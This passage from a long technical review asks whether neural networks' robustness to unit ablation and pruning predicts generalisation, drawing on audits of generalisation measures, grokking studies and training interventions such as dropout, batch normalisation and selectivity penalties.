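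To correct for this, they compare networks that differ in only one hyperparameter, calculate tau within each such group, and average the results for each hyperparameter. The depth measure then scores only 0.11 on average. Kuhn and colleagues did the same for their 324 networks. In the table below, the "without dropout" column gives the average result for the four hyperparameters other than dropout.

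| Measure | Dropout rate | Depth | Width | Data augmentation | Weight decay | Average | Without dropout | All networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prunability, smallest weights first | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Prunability, random weights | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| Random perturbation | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
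| Speed of training | 0.81 | 0.42 | −0.06 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| Best single margin statistic | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| Normalised margins | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.81 |

Prunability predicts the generalisation gap mostly when networks differ in dropout rate. It is weakly related to the gap among networks that differ only in width or depth, and unrelated to it among those that differ only in data augmentation or weight decay. Its overall tau is still high because two thirds of all pairs among the 324 networks have different dropout rates.

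Dropout could produce this correlation even if robustness and generalisation don't affect each other. It trains a network to work with missing parts, which should make the network easier to prune, and it also reduces overfitting. A higher dropout rate would then make networks more robust and narrow the generalisation gap. Alternatively, dropout might improve generalisation by making networks more robust. Both explanations would produce the same correlation, so it can't show which is right.

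Every measure in the table does best on the dropout column, so this is not a weakness specific to prunability. Prunability scores slightly higher than random perturbation, 0.22 against 0.20, but falls slightly behind when that column is excluded. Normalised margins keep a clear lead without it, mainly because they also do well on depth.

The speed-of-training measure shows how strongly dropout can affect these results. Kuhn and colleagues add up a network's loss over training and reverse the sign, so a high value means the network learned quickly. Among the 324 networks, those that learned quickly generalised worse, with a tau of 0.71, probably because dropout slows learning while reducing overfitting. When the researchers later varied only the width of their networks, those that learned quickly had lower test error instead.

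The results for weight decay and data augmentation may also be near zero because changing either setting barely changes the gap. The order of the networks within a group would then be mostly noise, which no measure can predict. All the measures do badly on both columns, which fits this explanation. The low averages may therefore understate how well prunability would work where the gaps differ more.

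Kuhn and colleagues also calculated the conditional mutual information between each measure and the gap, a test proposed by Jiang and colleagues. For each pair of networks, they recorded which one had the higher value of the measure and which had the larger gap. They then calculated how much the first comparison helps predict the second when up to two hyperparameters of both networks are known, and kept the lowest result over all choices of hyperparameters. The scale runs from 0 (no help) to 1 (perfect prediction).

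With the hyperparameters known, prunability scored 0.03 and normalised margins 0.18. Without them, prunability's tau of 0.65 corresponds to a score of about 0.33, so knowing the hyperparameters removes about nine tenths of the information in prunability. For margins, the same calculation gives a fall from about 0.54 to 0.18, or two thirds. Kuhn and colleagues conclude that prunability is somewhat less likely than margins to have a direct causal connection with generalisation.

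### Varying only the width

Kuhn and colleagues ran two further experiments in which dropout could not be the common cause, because only the networks' width changed. They chose a setting with double descent, in which the test loss falls, rises, then falls again as networks get wider. Many measures of complexity only increase with width, so they cannot follow this pattern.

One experiment used convolutional networks of 32 different widths, each trained on CIFAR-100 from five random starts. Prunability had a tau of 0.36 with test loss, compared with 0.14 for random perturbation and 0.13 for margins. With test error, its tau was only 0.13, while that of margins was 0.43. Prunability therefore tracked test loss better than test error. The two can differ because test error counts only wrong answers, while test loss also depends on how confident the network is in each answer.

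With ResNet-18 networks of varying width, prunability did better, with a tau of 0.48 for test loss and 0.76 for test error. Margins had a higher tau for test loss (0.56) but a lower one for test error (0.39), while random perturbation nearly matched prunability on test error (0.74). Prunability's 0.76 may partly reflect network width, though. A simple measure of the size of the weights had a tau of −0.92 with test error, and speed of training had one of −0.94, which suggests that test error fell almost steadily as the networks got wider. Any measure that rises or falls steadily with width would then have a tau of large magnitude, whether or not it had anything to do with overfitting.

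These experiments show that the link between prunability and generalisation does not depend entirely on dropout. However, width may itself affect both prunability and generalisation, so it replaces dropout as a possible common cause.

### Audits of generalisation measures

Four large audits have tested many proposed measures of generalisation under the same conditions. None of them lists unit ablation among its measures, so it is unknown how ablation AUC would have performed. But they show how often a measure that works in one set of networks fails in another.

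The earliest comparison is by Jiang and colleagues, who trained over 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. They varied seven hyperparameters and tested how well about 40 measures correlated with generalisation. They trained every network to the same training loss, so differences in how well the networks fitted their training data could not explain the results. Measures of flatness did best overall, and many measures based on the size of the weights correlated in the wrong direction.

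Jiang and colleagues also warn about two kinds of experiment common in ablation research. Training on different shares of random labels changes the dataset artificially, so the conclusions may not apply to typical networks. Varying only one or two hyperparameters is risky because those hyperparameters may themselves cause the changes in both the measure and generalisation. The 200-network comparison varied one hyperparameter and the 192-network sweep varied two.

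Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argue in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that even averaging over hyperparameters is too lenient a test, because a measure can do well on average and still fail completely in some cases. They compared 24 measures on over 1.6 million pairs of experiments and scored each one by its worst case. No measure did better than chance, and for every measure there was some change of settings where it always predicted the wrong direction. Most measures reliably predicted the effect of more training data, but all predicted the effects of width and depth poorly.

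This is a demanding standard, and Dziugaite and colleagues treat failing it as a starting point for finding out where a measure works. Prunability would fail it too. Even averaged over many groups of networks, its tau for weight decay is zero, which means that it orders networks correctly about half the time, no better than chance.

In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) looked for a different weakness. They call a measure fragile if small changes to training alter it drastically but barely affect the network's performance. One example is the path norm, which adds up the strengths of all the paths through a network. In a 50-layer residual network trained on clothing images, switching the optimiser lowered the path norm from about 100,000 to about 0.1 when the training set was small. Reducing the learning rate to a tenth then raised it to between 100,000 and a million. Neither change had much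 effect on the test error.

A measure based on PAC-Bayes theory was less sensitive to such changes, but it gave nearly the same values for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, even though the network's error differed greatly across the three. Zhang and Louis also prove that in some networks, two training schedules can produce identical predictions at every step while the weights grow to very different sizes, so measures that depend on weight size can differ by orders of magnitude.

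Rescaling the weights without changing the activations should not affect ablation AUC, which depends only on the answers a network gives with some units turned off. Ablation AUC could still change when the test error does not, for example if an optimiser spreads information over more or fewer units. Running the same audit on ablation AUC would test this, by changing one training setting at a time and checking whether it moves while the test error stays the same.

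*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues, 2026), the most recent audit, examined six families of measures in three types of convolutional network. The networks were trained on normal CIFAR-10 images and tested on corrupted or slightly altered ones. Measures that worked on clean images did not reliably work on the altered ones. Reliability also depended on which hyperparameter varied. In one type of network, many measures were close to chance or worse at ranking networks that differed only in learning rate, but did better when only weight decay varied.

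Nakai and colleagues also tested how well each measure could select a network, much as Morcos and colleagues had done with AUC. The aim was to pick the network whose accuracy differed least between the training images and the altered ones. Their score is 0 for choosing the best network and 1 for choosing the worst. The best flatness measure scored 0.13, and a measure of how much small changes in the input affect the loss scored 0.14. Choosing at random scored 0.39. These results cover only networks that fitted their training data closely.

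Nakai and colleagues also included a much simpler measure, accuracy on clean images held back from training. It scored 0.18, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped, so the specialised measures had no clear advantage over it. Morcos and colleagues suggested that AUC could be useful where labelled data is scarce, because the images normally held back for validation could be used for training instead. They did not test whether AUC selects networks as well as accuracy on a small validation set does.

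## Following one network through training

When researchers compare different networks, another difference, such as the use of dropout, may explain both robustness and test accuracy. Researchers can avoid this by saving copies of a single network as it trains (checkpoints) and ablating each copy. The design, data and training method then stay the same, and researchers can test whether robustness changes when the network starts or stops generalising.

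### Overfitting and early stopping

A network's training loss usually keeps falling throughout training. Its test loss also falls at first, but may then start to rise as the network fits details that do not carry over to new images. Early stopping means ending training at about this point, which normally requires images held back from training.

Morcos and colleagues tested whether ablation AUC could be used to decide when to stop training without held-back images. They trained a fully connected network on MNIST for 640 epochs (passes through the training data) and tracked its AUC, training loss and test loss. The AUC began to fall when the two losses began to diverge. This result comes from one network. The losses can also diverge while the test loss is still falling, in which case stopping when the AUC began to fall would end training too early.

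They also followed a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 through training. Its AUC tended to be high when its test loss was low (Spearman correlation −0.728). Part of this correlation could come from the start of training, when the test loss is high and, as in the comparisons across networks, the AUC can be low just because the network has not yet fitted its training data. A correlation over only the checkpoints that had already fitted the training data would be more informative.

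Collins and colleagues trained three CIFAR-10 networks from different starting weights for 10,000 batches of 100 images, or 20 epochs. They recorded the test error every half epoch and calculated AUCs for random ablation and for their compression method, NMF, in the last three convolutional layers. The networks began to overfit after about five epochs. In all three, the NMF AUC peaked almost exactly when test error was lowest. They also plotted the AUC for random ablation but do not claim a similar match. This fits their comparison of 96 networks, in which random ablation tracked test error less closely than NMF did.

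The match for NMF is less precise than it sounds, because the curves were smoothed with a radius of two epochs, which is wide for a 20-epoch run. The three networks also had the same settings and overfitted at about the same time, so any measure that tends to peak around the fifth epoch would match in all of them. A stronger test would change when overfitting starts, for example by using fewer training images, and check whether the peak moves with it.

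### Shared time trends

Each checkpoint in a training run starts from the weights of the previous one, so its AUC and test loss are usually close to the previous checkpoint's. A hundred checkpoints may therefore contain little more information than a handful, and the usual significance tests do not apply because they assume independent observations.

Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, show how large this problem can be. A random walk is a series in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. Two random walks generated independently often drift in the same or opposite directions for long stretches. In 1926, the statistician Udny Yule called the resulting correlation "nonsense correlation" (*Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, 2026).

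More data does not help, because the standard deviation of the Spearman correlation between two random walks does not shrink to zero as the walks get longer. Xie and Zhu proved that it approaches 0.471. With 100 independent pairs of measurements, the standard deviation would be about 0.10, and a correlation of −0.728 would be more than seven standard deviations from zero. Between two long random walks, the same correlation is only about one and a half standard deviations from zero, which is not unusual.

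Training curves can correlate even more strongly than random walks do, because many of them move mainly in one direction. If test accuracy and the size of the weights both rise throughout training, their rank correlation is exactly 1, and each has the same rank correlation with elapsed training time. Any two quantities that change steadily during training will be correlated.

A turning point is better evidence than an overall correlation, because a steady trend cannot produce a turning point. In this respect, the falling AUC on MNIST and the NMF peaks are more informative than the correlation of −0.728, even though they come from only a few networks. Researchers could also correlate the changes between checkpoints instead of the values, which removes steady trends but makes the results noisier. Another option is to treat each run as a single observation and test over many runs whether AUC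 tends to peak later when test loss reaches its minimum later.

### Grokking

Training and test accuracy usually rise at about the same time, so it is hard to tell whether a change in robustness is linked to one or the other. In grokking, which Power and colleagues first described in 2022, the two rises happen at different times, with test accuracy rising suddenly long after training accuracy has reached its maximum.

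The standard example is modular addition, the clock-like arithmetic that Liu and Lu's networks learned. With a modulus of 53 (a 53-hour clock), 30 + 40 gives 17. There are 53 × 53 = 2,809 possible sums, and researchers train the network on some of them and test it on the rest. The network soon gets all the training sums right while failing on almost all the others. Much later, its test accuracy rises quickly, often to nearly 100%.

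Grokking is useful for ablation research because one network first memorises and then generalises, with the same training accuracy in both phases, so ablation curves for the training data would start at the same height. However, grokking is unusual. Outside artificial tasks like this one, researchers have mostly had to induce it by starting training with greatly enlarged weights, as *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out.

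### The dropout robustness curve

In *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, Salah and Yevick (2025) tested robustness during grokking by applying dropout to checkpoints. Their network had one hidden layer of 256 units and learned addition modulo 53 from half of all possible sums. They kept each checkpoint's weights fixed and switched off random units while evaluating it on the test sums. This is close to random ablation, although dropout usually also scales up the remaining activations and draws a new set of units for each input.

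One experiment measured the variance of each checkpoint's accuracy over 100 passes through the test sums with a dropout rate of 0.3. The variance was negligible while the network was memorising, rose quickly when it began to generalise, and fell to almost zero once test accuracy reached its maximum.

In the other, they plotted test accuracy against dropout rates from 0 to 0.9, which they call a dropout robustness curve. The curves changed as follows:

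| Epochs of training | Test accuracy under dropout |
|---|---|
| Up to about 500 | Close to zero at every dropout rate |
| 1,000 | Starting to rise, but reduced by even small amounts of dropout |
| About 1,500 | Largely unaffected below a rate of 0.2, with no large drop until 0.5 |
| 2,000 and 2,500 | At its maximum without dropout |

Salah and Yevick conclude that a network becomes less sensitive to changes in its structure as it generalises. But their test accuracy curves cannot show whether the generalising network is more robust than the memorising one. Before generalisation, test accuracy is near zero even without dropout, so dropout can hardly lower it. If a dropout rate of 0.2 cut the memorising network's *training* accuracy from 100% to 30%, the test curve would still be flat near zero, as it would be if dropout had no effect.

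The comparison between 1,000 and 1,500 epochs is more useful, because by then test accuracy is high enough for ablation to lower it. It suggests that correct answers on new sums become harder to disrupt as the network generalises better. This could be because the correct answer scores only slightly above the alternatives at first and further above them later. Either way, both checkpoints come from after the network had started to generalise.

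The peak in variance is also weak evidence, because the variance has to be small when average accuracy is close to 0 or 1. If almost every answer is wrong in every pass, the accuracy can hardly vary between passes, and the same is true if almost every answer is right. Suppose that dropout makes each of *n* test answers correct with probability *p*, independently of the others. The variance of the accuracy is then:

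*variance = p(1 − p) / n*

This is about 13 times as large when *p* is 50% as when it is 2% or 98%. A peak would therefore appear midway through grokking even if the network's structure were no more sensitive than before. The peak would be evidence of greater sensitivity only if the measured variance exceeded this formula's prediction by more during the transition than before or after it.

### Measuring robustness on the training data

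The simplest fix is to plot, for each checkpoint, training accuracy against the share of units ablated. Salah and Yevick's network reached its maximum training accuracy after about 300 epochs, and its test accuracy started to rise at around 450, so a checkpoint between the two would represent the memorising phase. If generalisation makes networks more robust, the curve for that checkpoint should fall faster than the curves for checkpoints after 1,500 epochs. No study appears to have published these curves for grokking, but several have published something similar.

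*Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (2021) tracks the effect of removing random units over the course of training, although not in grokking. It measures the training error of image classifiers that use only a random subset of the units in their last hidden layer, which amounts to ablating the others. The full network reached zero training error at epoch 160. Subsets of 128 and 256 units reached it over the next 20 epochs or so, while the error of 64-unit subsets levelled off. Robustness to losing units can thus keep growing after the network has fitted its training data. But the network had no separate memorising phase to compare with, so further training alone could explain this growth.

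Lin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Network dynamics-based framework for understanding deep neural networks*, measured robustness on the training data during grokking, but they disturbed weights instead of removing units. They induced grokking in a network with two hidden layers of 200 units by training it on only 1,000 MNIST digits, with large starting weights and little weight decay. At each stage, they added increasing noise to the weights until accuracy on the training digits fell to 50%. The noise level the network could tolerate jumped when grokking began.

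Training accuracy was already close to 100% before the jump, so low starting accuracy cannot explain it. Lin and colleagues also scaled the noise to the spread of the weights. The weights shrank rapidly just before grokking, and noise of a fixed size would have done more damage to smaller weights. The result is therefore better evidence that robustness rises with generalisation than the dropout robustness curve is. It may not apply to ablation, since tolerating small changes to every weight is different from tolerating the loss of whole units.

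Tan and Huang (2023), in *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint*, added noise to the training inputs and measured how much the network's outputs changed:

*perturbation error = sum over training examples of ‖f(x + noise) − f(x)‖²*

Here *f(x)* is the network's output for input *x*. On both MNIST and addition modulo 113, this error fell after training accuracy had reached 100%. On MNIST, their training loss pushed the outputs towards fixed values of 0 and 1, so the fall probably reflects greater stability. For modular addition, they used a loss that does not fix the size of the outputs, so smaller outputs would reduce the error even if the network's answers were no more stable. Tolerance of input noise is also a less direct guide to memorisation, because Ren and colleagues found no consistent relationship between it and the share of random labels.

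One result might seem to point the other way. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks on addition modulo 31 and measured how evenly the outgoing weights were spread over the 256 units of the first hidden layer. If *aⱼ* is the size of unit *j*'s outgoing weights and *n* is the number of units, their measure is:

*participation = (sum of aⱼ)² / (n × sum of aⱼ²)*

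Participation equals 1 if all units have equally large outgoing weights and 1/*n* if only one unit has nonzero outgoing weights. In five runs, it was at least 0.997 at epoch 100, when the networks had just fitted their training data. By the time test accuracy reached 95%, between epochs 1,250 and 1,500, participation had fallen to between 0.59 and 0.67, equivalent to about 160 units with equal weights and the rest with none. It changed little after that.

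Sager and colleagues found that fully trained networks with more evenly spread weights tolerated random ablation better, with an area under the test accuracy curve of 0.77, compared with 0.67 for networks with concentrated weights. If the same relationship held during training, networks would become less robust as they grokked. However, the even spread at epoch 100 may be left over from the random starting weights, which are about equally large for every unit. A network that stores different answers in different units could also have evenly spread weights and still be fragile. The ablation experiments covered only trained networks, so they do not show whether robustness rises or falls during grokking.

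Hutchison and Yevick (2025), in *Grokking in the Ising Model*, also found that many units became inactive during grokking. Ablating an inactive unit does no damage, but having many inactive units does not necessarily make the network more robust, because removing 30% of all units at random still removes, on average, 30% of the active ones.

Their task also provides another way to avoid the problem of low test accuracy. They trained networks to sort small grids of magnetic spins into four energy classes, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Test accuracy stayed at about 55% without weight decay and eventually rose to about 83% with it. Both figures are well above chance, so even ablation curves for test accuracy would have room to fall.

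### Separating generalisation from training time

Training accuracy curves would solve the problem of low test accuracy, but robustness and generalisation could still both change simply because training continues. A network that has grokked has also trained for longer, which can widen its margins or shrink its weights. Researchers would need to compare it with networks that trained for just as long without generalising.

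*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) uses this design for a different measure, effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that a layer's weights use. In 15 networks that grokked, the effective rank of the first layer fell from 116.1 to 104.0 on average, or 10.5%. In five networks trained on random labels, it fell by only 1.1%, so training time alone is unlikely to explain the larger fall. However, the random-label networks were imperfect controls because they ended with a training accuracy of only 84%. The paper also compares 29 transformers (the type of network behind most language models) that grokked with seven runs that memorised their training data and never generalised. All of them had memorised it by step 250. Ablating both groups at the same later steps would show whether robustness is related to generalisation or to training time.

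Runs in which generalisation later gets worse would provide another test. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) found that test accuracy can drop substantially after grokking if training continues long enough, which the paper calls anti-grokking. If ablation robustness rose during grokking and fell during the collapse, a steady time trend could not explain both changes. Lin and colleagues saw a similar but slow decline in their MNIST network's test accuracy late in training. Over the same period, the network's tolerance of weight noise fluctuated more and more rather than falling steadily.

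Test accuracy can also rise late without a change from memorising to generalising. Lin and colleagues saw this in a 23-layer network with batch normalisation, which standardises test images using averages collected earlier in training. When they used the statistics of the current batch instead, the delay disappeared. The network's weights could already classify new images, but the outdated averages had lowered its test accuracy. An ablation study of such a network would therefore have no memorising phase to measure.

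## Changing the training method to change robustness

Comparing existing networks cannot show whether robustness helps them generalise, because a third factor such as dropout or width may produce both. A better test is to change robustness through training and measure performance on new data. If robustness causes generalisation, training methods that make networks more robust should also reduce overfitting. If generalisation causes robustness, or something else causes both, it should be possible to make a network more robust without reducing overfitting.

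In practice, every training method changes several things at once. The most informative results are therefore those where robustness and generalisation come apart.

### Dropout and copied information

Dropout is the obvious way to train for robustness, but Morcos and colleagues argued that a network could cope with it and still memorise. Suppose one unit holds information that the network needs to recall some of its training labels. Whenever dropout switches that unit off, the network gets those examples wrong. It can avoid this by storing the same information in several units, so that losing one of them does no harm. (It is possible to split a unit into copies without changing any of the network's answers.)

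Training with dropout only encourages a network to keep as many copies of a piece of information as the dropout rate requires. If three units hold the same information, the chance of losing all three is one in a thousand when a tenth of the units are off, but one in eight when half are off. A memorising network should therefore be robust to ablation up to roughly the dropout rate used in training and fragile beyond it.

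Morcos and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST with dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, using either true or fully shuffled labels. All the networks lost little training accuracy until the share of ablated units reached their dropout rate. Beyond that point, the networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster. Those trained on true labels stayed robust, to about the same degree at all three dropout rates.

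The shuffled-label networks show that a network can tolerate some missing units without having learned anything that generalises. An ablation test that stopped at 20% of units might therefore find no difference between memorising and generalising networks trained with a dropout rate of 0.3. However, higher dropout rates made shuffled labels harder to fit, so the memorising networks did not all start from the same training accuracy.

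The networks trained on true labels were robust to much more damage than dropout had prepared them for. Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026), in *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*, measured how far this extra robustness goes. They trained networks on MNIST with true labels and varied the dropout rate separately during training and testing. They ran training 20 times for each setting and tested each trained network with 100 random sets of units removed.

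Networks trained on more images had a lower test loss when few units were missing, but a higher test loss when many were missing. For networks trained with a dropout rate of 0.1, the switch came when about 60% of units were missing, six times the share missing in training. For a training dropout rate of about 0.25, it came at about 70%.

Raising the dropout rate therefore made these networks somewhat more robust, whereas Morcos and colleagues saw little difference between rates. A shift of this size may be hard to see in accuracy curves, and Pan and colleagues found that accuracy fell too gradually to locate the switch precisely. Their networks were also narrower, with 50 to 200 units per layer compared with 2,048 in those of Morcos and colleagues. Training for robustness also had a limit, because Pan and colleagues' networks could not learn the task at all above a dropout rate of about 0.7.

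Networks that generalise well also contain a lot of copied information, so its presence is not a sign of memorisation. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) tested wide image classifiers using only a random subset of the units in their last hidden layer. As the subsets grew, their test error approached that of an ensemble, a group of networks whose answers are combined. The remaining difference was inversely proportional to the square root of the subset's size, so using four times as many units halved it. The test error of whole networks followed the same rule as they became wider. One would expect this if many units carry noisy versions of the same information, because using more of them averages out the errors. If so, extra width could improve both robustness and generalisation.

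### When dropout helps and when it doesn't

Even a little dropout can change how quickly a network generalises. Hutchison and Yevick added dropout to networks they trained to sort grids of magnetic spins by energy. A rate of 0.04, which switched off about six of the 144 units in each layer at a time, sped up generalisation and suppressed grokking.

At dropout rates above about 0.05, the number of active units stayed roughly constant instead of falling, and training and test accuracy rose at about the same time. Hutchison and Yevick suggest that randomly removing units prevents a small, stable group of active units from forming. They did not ablate the trained networks, so the earlier generalisation could have come from greater robustness or from some other effect of dropout.

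Dropout can make language models perform worse. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained BERT, which fills in missing words, and two sizes of Pythia, which predicts the next word. The models went through their training text only once, which leaves little opportunity for overfitting. Those trained without dropout did better at predicting held-out text and on tests of grammar and question answering. Using dropout only in the first 35% of training was also worse than not using it.

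Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout makes a model store several independent copies of each fact, much as in the copying argument. To look for these copies, they tried to change individual facts in the BERT models. One editing method succeeded more often in models trained without dropout, as expected if they stored fewer copies. Another worked equally well with and without dropout, so the evidence for copies is mixed. They did not measure ablation robustness either. Still, if dropout did make these models more robust, this did not improve their predictions on new text. Dropout may mainly help when there is overfitting to prevent.

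### Batch normalisation

Morcos and colleagues also trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with and without batch normalisation, which standardises activations within each batch of images. They tested four networks of each kind, using ten random ablation orders for each. The networks with batch normalisation were consistently and substantially more robust.

They also had lower class selectivity, which measures how much more strongly a unit responds to its preferred class than to the others:

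*selectivity = (average for preferred class − average for other classes) / (average for preferred class + average for other classes)*

A unit with an average activation of 6 for ships and 2 for all other images has a selectivity of 4/8, or 0.5. A unit that responds only to ships scores 1, and one that responds equally to every class scores 0. Many units were highly selective in networks trained without batch normalisation. Units in networks trained with it were much less selective, but their activations carried more information about the class overall (higher mutual information). With batch normalisation, a typical unit seems to have carried some information about many classes instead of a lot about one. If several units help to recognise each class, losing any one of them should do less damage.

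Batch normalisation often improves test accuracy, so this result fits the idea that robustness helps networks generalise. But batch normalisation also makes training more stable, allows higher learning rates and adds noise, because each image's activations depend on the other images in its batch. Any of these effects, rather than robustness, could explain the improvement. Batch normalisation may also affect the ablation test directly, by keeping a few units with very large activations from dominating the next layer. In El Helou and colleagues' MNIST networks with 75% wrong labels, however, batch normalisation alone barely changed robustness or test accuracy.

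### Making units contribute more equally

Shao, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Channel Equilibrium Networks for Learning Deep Representation*, tried to make networks rely on more of their units. They noticed that networks with batch normalisation and ReLUs often contain units whose activations are always close to zero, which leaves the network dependent on the rest. They added a "channel equilibrium block", which reduces the correlations between units and increases their activations.

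On ImageNet, the block raised the accuracy of a 50-layer residual network from 76.6% to 78.3%, and the accuracy of MobileNetV2, a smaller network, from 72.5% to 74.6%. Both also lost accuracy more slowly when Shao and colleagues ablated random units in the networks' first normalisation layers.

Part of the gain came from better learning in general, since the residual network's *training* error fell too. A further experiment on CIFAR-10 controlled for this by training networks with and without the block to the same training error, with various fractions of the labels wrong. The networks with the block had lower test error in every case. This is better evidence that the block reduces overfitting, although it does not show that robustness was the reason.

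By contrast, they found that switchable normalisation, which learns to choose between several kinds of normalisation, gave the same residual network a worse ablation curve than batch normalisation did, although its accuracy was slightly higher (76.9% against 76.6%). The 0.3-point difference in accuracy is small, but the result suggests that a change in training can reduce robustness without reducing accuracy.

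### Training for or against class selectivity

Batch normalisation changes selectivity only as a by-product. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, controlled it directly by adding a term to the training loss:

*loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity*

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They tried a range of values on three convolutional networks, training 20 copies with each setting. Reducing selectivity had these effects (Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet):

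| Network and dataset | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | Reduced from 0.35 to 0.22 | Up from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | Reduced from 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Reduced about 2.5 times | No change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Reduced about 20 times | Down about 2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Reduced 5 times | Down 0.5 points |
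| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Reduced 10 times | Down about 1 point |

Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks. In ResNet-18, even the smallest increase tested lowered accuracy somewhat, and the largest cut it to about 25%.

Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective weighted mixtures of units and found that these, like single units, became less selective under the penalty. The networks had therefore not simply moved their selectivity from single units to mixtures, where the penalty would not detect it.

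This intervenes more directly than batch normalisation does, but on selectivity rather than robustness. A unit with the same average response to every class can still be essential, and whether removing selective units does more damage is a separate question. The main experiments measured test accuracy rather than robustness to ablation, so they show that high selectivity can harm a network, but not that it does so by making the network fragile. Reducing selectivity helped in only one of the three networks.

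### Removing units during training

Unlike dropout, pruning during training removes units permanently and lets the rest of the network adapt. In *The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning*, Bartoldson, Morcos and colleagues (2019) pruned whole filters, which amounts to ablating units, to test whether damage during training improves the final network.

They measured the damage from each round of pruning by the immediate fall in test accuracy:

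*instability = (accuracy before pruning − accuracy after pruning) / accuracy before pruning*

*stability = 1 − instability*

If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, instability is 0.25 and stability is 0.75. Bartoldson and colleagues varied stability by removing the smallest filters, the largest filters or random ones, and by removing more or fewer at a time. They kept the total number removed the same, so differences in network size could not explain the results.

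Less stable pruning led to better final accuracy on CIFAR-10. The correlation between stability and final test accuracy was −0.73 for VGG11, a convolutional network, and −0.43 for ResNet-18. Removing the largest filters initially reduced accuracy more than removing the smallest, but the networks recovered and ended up more accurate. All the networks reached 100% training accuracy, so those with higher test accuracy had smaller generalisation gaps. The same pattern appeared in three residual networks trained with weight decay and data augmentation.

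Stability here describes the effect of a round of pruning during training, and it depends heavily on which filters the researchers chose to remove, so this result does not show that fragile networks generalise better. After training, the networks that had gone through less stable pruning were at flatter minima, meaning they tolerated larger changes to their weights. Flatter networks also generalised better. Bartoldson and colleagues did not test the finished networks with unit ablation, so it remains unclear whether the flatter ones could also lose more units.

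The benefit did not depend on making the network smaller. Setting the chosen filters to zero for 50 batches and then letting them train again gave much the same final accuracy as pruning them permanently. Adding random noise to the weights also helped if it lasted long enough. Pruning therefore seems to work here much as dropout does, by disturbing the network while it can still adapt.

More damage did not always improve the results. Removing more of the largest filters at a time made the final network worse, and with heavier pruning of ResNet-18, removing the largest filters no longer gave better results than removing the smallest.

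### Controlling reliance on single units directly

In 2018, Morcos and colleagues proposed penalising networks during training for relying on single directions. Experiments that alter training to change robustness are still rare. The closest recent example is by Sager and colleagues, who changed the learning rule for modular addition so that every unit had outgoing weights of similar size. As described earlier, networks with evenly spread weights tolerated random ablation better than those with concentrated weights.

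To separate the effect of the weights from that of the learning rule, they then added a constraint that kept the outgoing weights even without changing the gradients used for learning. The network showed the same tolerance of random ablation, so its robustness seems to depend on how evenly the weights are spread, whatever causes the spread.

This difference in structure need not affect generalisation. With 2,048 units, networks trained with and without the equalising rule both reached an accuracy of 0.998 on new sums. When Sager and colleagues pruned them one unit at a time until accuracy fell to 0.95, 33 to 98 units remained in the ordinary networks and 138 to 229 in the equalised ones. However, an accuracy of 0.998 leaves almost no room for improvement, so this experiment could not have detected a benefit from robustness.

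Ordinary methods for reducing overfitting can make a network depend on fewer units. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) compared networks with 200 hidden units, trained with or without penalties on large weights. All of them reached over 90% accuracy. Removing the 40 units that contributed most reduced the accuracy of the penalised networks to chance, but that of the unpenalised network only to 50%. The effect was greater with an L1 penalty, which leaves few units active, than with an L2 penalty, which mainly shrinks large weights. Because the removed units were chosen for their contribution, the penalised networks might not have been more fragile under random ablation.

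### Cause, common cause or side effect

Robustness alone is not enough for generalisation, since dropout can make a network robust even when it has only memorised shuffled labels. It is less clear whether more robustness helps a network that has something general to learn. The channel equilibrium block is the best evidence that it does, because it improved both robustness and accuracy, but it also improved training in other ways. The result for switchable normalisation suggests that robustness and accuracy do not always change together.

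A common cause fits the evidence better than the idea that robustness itself makes networks generalise. Disturbing a network during training with dropout, pruning or noise can lead to solutions that both tolerate damage and generalise. Greater width may have a similar effect by adding redundant units. In either case, robustness could still be a useful sign of good training.

Robustness may also be partly a side effect of learning a general rule. This would explain why MNIST networks trained on true labels tolerated losing far more units than dropout had removed during training, while those trained on shuffled labels did not. A network that has learned the general shape of a handwritten seven can use the same units to recognise thousands of sevens, and many of those units may provide overlapping evidence.

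Sager and colleagues' constraint on outgoing weights could help separate these explanations if researchers applied it to a task where networks overfit, such as CIFAR-10 with a small training set. They would need to train networks with and without the constraint to the same training accuracy, then check that the constrained networks were more robust. If the constrained networks also had higher test accuracy, robustness would be a much more plausible cause of generalisation; otherwise, a common cause or a side effect would be more likely.

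## Mathematical arguments for and against the link

Experiments can show that robustness and generalisation go together in the networks researchers train, but not that they must. There are mathematical reasons to expect a link, although it is easy to construct networks that lack it.

### Description length

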